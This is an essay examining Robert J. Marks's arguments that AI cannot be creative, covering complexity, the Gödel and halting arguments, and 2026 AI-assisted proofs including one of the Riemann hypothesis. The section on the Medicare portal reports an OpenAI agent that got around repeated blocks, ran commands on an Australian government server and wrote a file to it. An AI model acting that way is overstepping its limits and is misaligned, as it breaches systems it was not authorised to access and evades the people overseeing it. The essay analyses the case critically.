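The last column of the table shows that the explosion depends on how the parts connect. If each sensor controls its own part of the job, the engineers can test the parts separately. Haug and colleagues also say that expertise and well-chosen tests reduce the danger. The lubricant WD-40 got its name because the fortieth formula worked, and they joke that a high school student would have ended up with WD-1024.

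Marks drops most of these qualifications when he addresses the public. On the Mind Matters (2021) podcast, he said he had vetoed a front-door lock that opens with a phone app because too much could go wrong, and that the number of ways things can go wrong increases exponentially with complexity. In a 2023 Newsmax column, which Mind Matters quoted, he wrote that a more complex system has more ways to respond and "more ways it can go wrong". The Daily Caller article says that complex AI is "doomed to make mistakes".

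But the paper's formula counts situations, and a system can get an enormous number of situations right if one method covers them all. A calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers has 10^20 possible inputs, and it works even though nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of them. More complex systems can even make fewer mistakes. Current language models are far more complex than the GPT-3 that couldn't name the president, and they rarely get that question wrong.

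Marks also counts the wrong thing in the Daily Caller article. He compares GPT-3's weights to the dials of a combination lock and says that nobody could check every setting. That is true, but nobody needs to, because users only encounter the one setting that training produced. The real difficulty is checking the inputs, because there are more possible questions than anyone could list. Any word in a question can also change the effect of the others, so a language model is close to the paper's worst case. Developers can test a sample of questions and hope that the model handles the rest similarly. Marks is right that this leaves room for nasty surprises, though we can't calculate how many from the formula.

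### The Medicare portal

Marks worries about people who trust such systems too much or design them badly. The paper's most alarming example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, didn't believe the warning, and may have saved millions of lives.

Marks does not worry about machines seizing power. The Daily Caller article says that AI becoming conscious and taking over the world "will never happen". In Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on The Laura Ingraham Show* (2023), he answers people who expect a takeover with "Look at history."

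An incident from June 2026 is a good test of this view. OpenAI's researchers asked an internal AI agent, a model that can act on the internet, to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

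At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around repeated blocks. It discovered that it could run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It used this to read parts of the internal program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

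OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly two months later, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, but it used an address for public tip-offs, and nobody noticed the email until the next day. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were only aggregated statistics.

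Much of this fits Marks's account. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend", and Marles says of the agent, "It wasn't asked to." The paper calls a situation that designers should have foreseen but didn't an overlooked known. Anyone who sends a program to gather data from the web should expect some websites to refuse. People also chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and the long delay shows how hard it is to check everything such a system does.

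The Medicare agent's case fits less well with the kind of failure that Marks usually describes. When Watson played *Jeopardy*, it repeated a wrong answer that another contestant had just given, because it lacked an ability that its programmers hadn't provided but could add. The Medicare agent did harm by using an ability it had, since finding an unknown hole in a government server takes skill. A module that made it better at its task might also have made it better at breaking in. It needed limits on what it could do and somebody watching it, and neither comes automatically as models improve. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found the same pattern across dozens of breaches, in which people set the goal and the agents improvised the means.

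None of this required the agent to understand anything in Marks's sense. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, made a similar point to the Science Media Centre about another OpenAI agent, which had hacked a startup during a test. He objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system had developed a mind or motive of its own. Marks could agree, but the agent's lack of a mind did not make the server any safer.

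This weakens his case against a takeover. In the Daily Caller he links the danger to AI becoming conscious, which he considers impossible. But a system can pursue a goal by means nobody wanted without being conscious, and the damage it can do depends on its abilities, its access and whether people can stop it. The Medicare breach is very far from a takeover and doesn't show that one is likely. History isn't much of a guide either, since earlier machines didn't look for ways around restrictions. Marks's "never" is also hard to reconcile with his own paper, which argues that nobody can foresee everything a sufficiently complex system will do.

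## Can progress in language models count against his non-computability thesis?

Marks sees no conflict between the progress of language models and his thesis. In a January 2026 letter to the IEEE, he calls the models "incredible" and expects them to "change the way we do everything", but says that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding. On this view, a program can keep improving at tasks that reduce to steps because people supply whatever creativity the improvement needs. When GPT-4o failed his counting test in 2024, he expected developers to fix the problem. In *Marvin Minsky Asks*, he called noticing such limits and designing the fix "a function of human intellect".

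His latest known statement on the question is in *Angus Menuge* (2 September 2026), a conversation with the philosopher on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. Marks distinguishes creativity from "horizontal innovation", which combines ideas people already have. He says that solving Goldbach's conjecture, the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis would take real creativity. If AI solved one of them "without human intervention", he says, he would reassess his view of AI, "but it isn't going to happen".

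Marks made this prediction eleven weeks before a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the proof counts against him depends partly on what his argument from non-computable problems rules out.

### People can't solve the halting problem either

Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem would distinguish people from computers only if people could solve it. Pat Flynn, who hosted the conversation with Menuge, said that "we can't solve it either", and Menuge agreed that people often can't tell whether they are in an endless loop.

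People struggle to work out whether even tiny programs stop. A Turing machine with five states has a table of only ten rules, yet the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, didn't settle which of these machines stop when started on a blank tape until 2024. The slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The participants relied heavily on programs that recognize various kinds of endless behaviour. They also found a six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, that they couldn't settle, because predicting its behaviour means solving a problem much like the Collatz problem.

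Menuge therefore makes a weaker claim, that people can at least sometimes notice a loop and break out of it by themselves, while a computer needs outside help. But a program can also do this without anyone adding code along the way. It can carry out a deterministic procedure, record the procedure's state after each step, and stop if exactly the same state comes up twice, since the procedure would then repeat forever. This method misses some endless processes, such as counting upwards, but people miss some too.

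### The argument from Gödel

Marks says his arguments echo those of Roger Penrose, who does try to show that people can do something no algorithm can. Penrose's argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and it goes back to *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) by the British philosopher John Lucas.

Take a formal system F, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically, and suppose that it covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly if F can't prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F can't prove G, and so G is true. Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

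1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly what some formal system F can prove.
2. Her reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove G.
4. But she knows that F is consistent, so she can see that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts step 1. No formal system, and so no computer, can match her.

The trouble is in step 4, as Hilary Putnam had already explained in *Minds and Machines* (1960). Gödel's theorem shows the mathematician that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To assert G itself, she has to know that F is consistent. If F describes all of her mathematical reasoning, it is enormously complicated, and she has no obvious way to find out whether it is consistent. Feeling sure isn't enough. Gottlob Frege felt sure of the axioms from which he had derived arithmetic until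 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a 1902 letter to him.

Penrose replied in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians don't need to inspect F, because they can trust that their own settled methods lead only to truths. A mathematician who supposed that she was F would then have to trust F too. She could therefore establish a Gödel statement that F couldn't prove even with this supposition added, which contradicts the supposition. David Chalmers considered this Penrose's best argument, but in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) he blamed the contradiction instead on the assumption that she can be certain her own reasoning is sound. A reasoner with this certainty runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. This would mean that nobody can have such certainty, and it leaves open whether mathematicians are computers.

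The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's version, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Penrose accepted some of the corrections but said that his main argument survived. Like Penrose, Feferman found it implausible that mathematicians think like machines, but he didn't think that Penrose's use of Gödel made the case any stronger.

The argument also applies poorly to language models, since they make mistakes and correct some of them, as mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a program may also guess, test the guess and take it back. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

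Penrose and Marks also explain the supposed human advantage differently. Penrose looks for a non-computable process in the physics of the brain. Marks doubts that the mind is only the brain, and in his letter to the IEEE he offers a second lecture that cites near-death experiences among the evidence.

### From non-computable problems to creativity

Even if Penrose were right about mathematicians, Marks would still have to connect non-computable problems with creativity in general. Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), a summary of another podcast, reports that he linked creativity to the halting problem and to Chaitin's number, whose digits encode which programs stop. But the summary says only that AI will never fully replicate creativity *if* creativity involves insights that no algorithm can compute, and neither the halting problem nor Chaitin's number gives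 any reason to think that it does.

In Turing's sense, a non-computable problem has infinitely many possible inputs and a right answer for each. "Write a good novel" isn't a problem of this kind, because nobody has defined the right answers. Any finite set of answers is computable, since a program can contain them all. Everything Newton wrote is a finite text, so a program could print it. That program would not be creative, but the example shows that Newton's creativity didn't consist in producing something non-computable. Marks has to argue that it lay in how Newton arrived at his ideas, but Turing's theorem doesn't distinguish creative processes from others.

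Marks also uses "non-algorithmic" more loosely, for things that nobody can put into instructions, such as the taste of a lemon. But our inability to write instructions for something doesn't prove that no program could do it. Nobody could write down exactly how to recognize a friend's face, yet neural networks learned to recognize faces from examples. Marks's own network also learned to forecast electricity demand from examples, without a written account of how Lloyd did it.

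### The Riemann hypothesis as a program that never stops

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain program runs forever. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published a simple version of the test that such a program can use. For a whole number *n*, let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n*, the sum of the numbers that divide *n* is at most

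*H* + e^*H* × ln *H*.

For 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28. *H* is about 3.103, and the formula gives about 28.32, so 12 narrowly passes. A program can test 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first number that fails. The program never stops if the Riemann hypothesis is true. An algorithm for the halting problem would therefore settle the hypothesis, as it would Goldbach's conjecture.

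On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

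So we now know that the program never stops. This is consistent with Turing's proof, which rules out a method that works for every program but not an answer for a single one. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially computable, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right.

Searching for a proof is computable too. A program can generate every possible Lean text in order of length and check each one, and if a proof exists, it will eventually find it. For a proof of 17 million lines, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, but a problem is non-computable only if no program could solve it even with unlimited time. Marks himself writes in his book that "all mathematical proofs are algorithmic".

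The halting theorem therefore gave no reason to think AI couldn't solve the Riemann hypothesis. To predict that it wouldn't, Marks needed the separate premise that finding such a proof takes an insight only people have. The events of 2026 are evidence about that premise.

### How much of the work was the AI's?

The Riemann proof doesn't meet Marks's condition, because a person was heavily involved. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have managed alone. According to Alpöge's account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then moved the search to a setting that might let him combine two ideas. Claude contributed a crucial suggestion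 near the end.

Marks said in September that when a person guides an AI to a proof, the credit should probably go to the person. Alpöge clearly deserves a lot of it, but giving him all of it would include credit for a suggestion he attributes to Claude.

Other results needed much less guidance. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and most came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). That month OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

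One version of the conjecture involves many clocks, each with only an hour hand, and a list of clues such as "clock A is three hours ahead of clock B". If all the clues are right, the puzzle is easy, because we can set one clock and work out the others from it. If some are wrong, we can only try to satisfy as many as possible. The conjecture implies that if the clocks have enough hours on them, it is NP-hard even to tell a list in which 99% of the clues can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. Roughly, a fast method for telling them apart would give fast methods for a huge range of other puzzles, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

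Complexity theorists had worked on the conjecture for more than twenty years without settling it. It is less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, but it is the kind of well-explored open problem that Marks asks for.

Marks could still classify the proof as horizontal innovation. In the podcast he applied that term to OpenAI's solution of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the AI had used an area of mathematics that nobody had tried on it. But the proofs people most admire often work this way too. Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* (2025) also proposes famous open problems as the test of creativity, and gives Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of real creativity. Wiles proved a result about elliptic curves and modular forms, and Fermat's theorem followed through a connection that other mathematicians had found.

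The article's other examples include Hannah Cairo, who disproved a 40-year-old conjecture at 17. She learned of the problem in a class at Berkeley, where her professor had assigned a simpler case as homework. Nobody credits him with her counterexample. If a student gets credit for solving a problem someone else posed, it's hard to see why a machine shouldn't get credit because someone gave it a one-line prompt.

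Sometimes the result isn't what the person asked for. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude was asked to try the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. According to the paper, which lists Claude as its author, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, so this case doesn't meet Marks's condition either. But it comes close to his older test, in which a creative computer goes beyond what its programmer intended.

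### AI that works on AI

It is easier to test Marks's claim that recognizing and fixing a program's limits is human work. According to Anthropic, Claude was at first sceptical of its own result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it, a small example of an AI recognizing that its work might be wrong.

Noticing a program's limits often only requires running a test and looking at the failures, which coding agents do routinely. Marks's example would be a fairly ordinary assignment for a coding agent, which would compare GPT-4o's counts with the right ones, see that they are wrong, and write a program that counts better. People still set most of the larger goals, which is a real difference, but Turing's theorem gives no reason to think it is permanent.

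### What would change the verdict?

Marks could respond to all of these results by pointing out that people built the systems, chose the goals and wrote the mathematics that the models learned from. In the *Quanta* report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Marks could also point out that a program can produce a correct proof without understanding it. He has made parts of this defence before, by crediting the person who guides the AI and by saying that AI "simulates" human beings without duplicating them. He isn't known to have applied it to the proofs of October and November.

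The point about earlier work is true, but it doesn't separate AI from human mathematicians, who also learn from their predecessors. The point about understanding is stronger. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code don't. Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is that people don't understand the proof, which leaves open whether Claude does. A long proof by a human could also fail to give people insight.

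If "understanding" a proof means consciously grasping it, an AI couldn't show that it understands by proving theorems. Marks treats pain in the same way. He mentions in the podcast that Japanese researchers have made artificial skin that can detect pain, and says that detecting it isn't feeling it. He may be right about the skin. But he could give the same answer whatever a machine did, so neither progress in what machines do nor their mistakes can be evidence for or against this part of the thesis. An accepted theory of which physical processes produce experience would help, because researchers could then look for those processes in a computer. No such theory exists, and Marks might reject one anyway, since he doubts that the mind is only physical.

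Marks's claim about creativity is testable as long as the test does not change. In a 2020 conversation at Mind Matters, he told Selmer Bringsjord that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers "without additional programming". ChatGPT can at least attempt both Go and checkers, though Marks could argue that its training text supplied the programming. In 2025, Mind Matters called solving problems like the Riemann hypothesis an "inarguable" benchmark. That August, Mind Matters specified that the AI must have no human assistance, and in September 2026 Marks also ruled out giving it a prompt.

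Other sceptics have gone further. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls a fellow researcher telling him, less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. That standard would also rule out most mathematicians, since very few have come up with a question that good.

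A fair test would fix the conditions in advance. Suppose someone gives an AI a famous problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture, in one sentence with no further help, and the AI returns a proof that passes checking. That would be creative by the standard we apply to people. Marks could still credit whoever typed the sentence, but then his claim that AI can't create would no longer predict anything about what AI will do.
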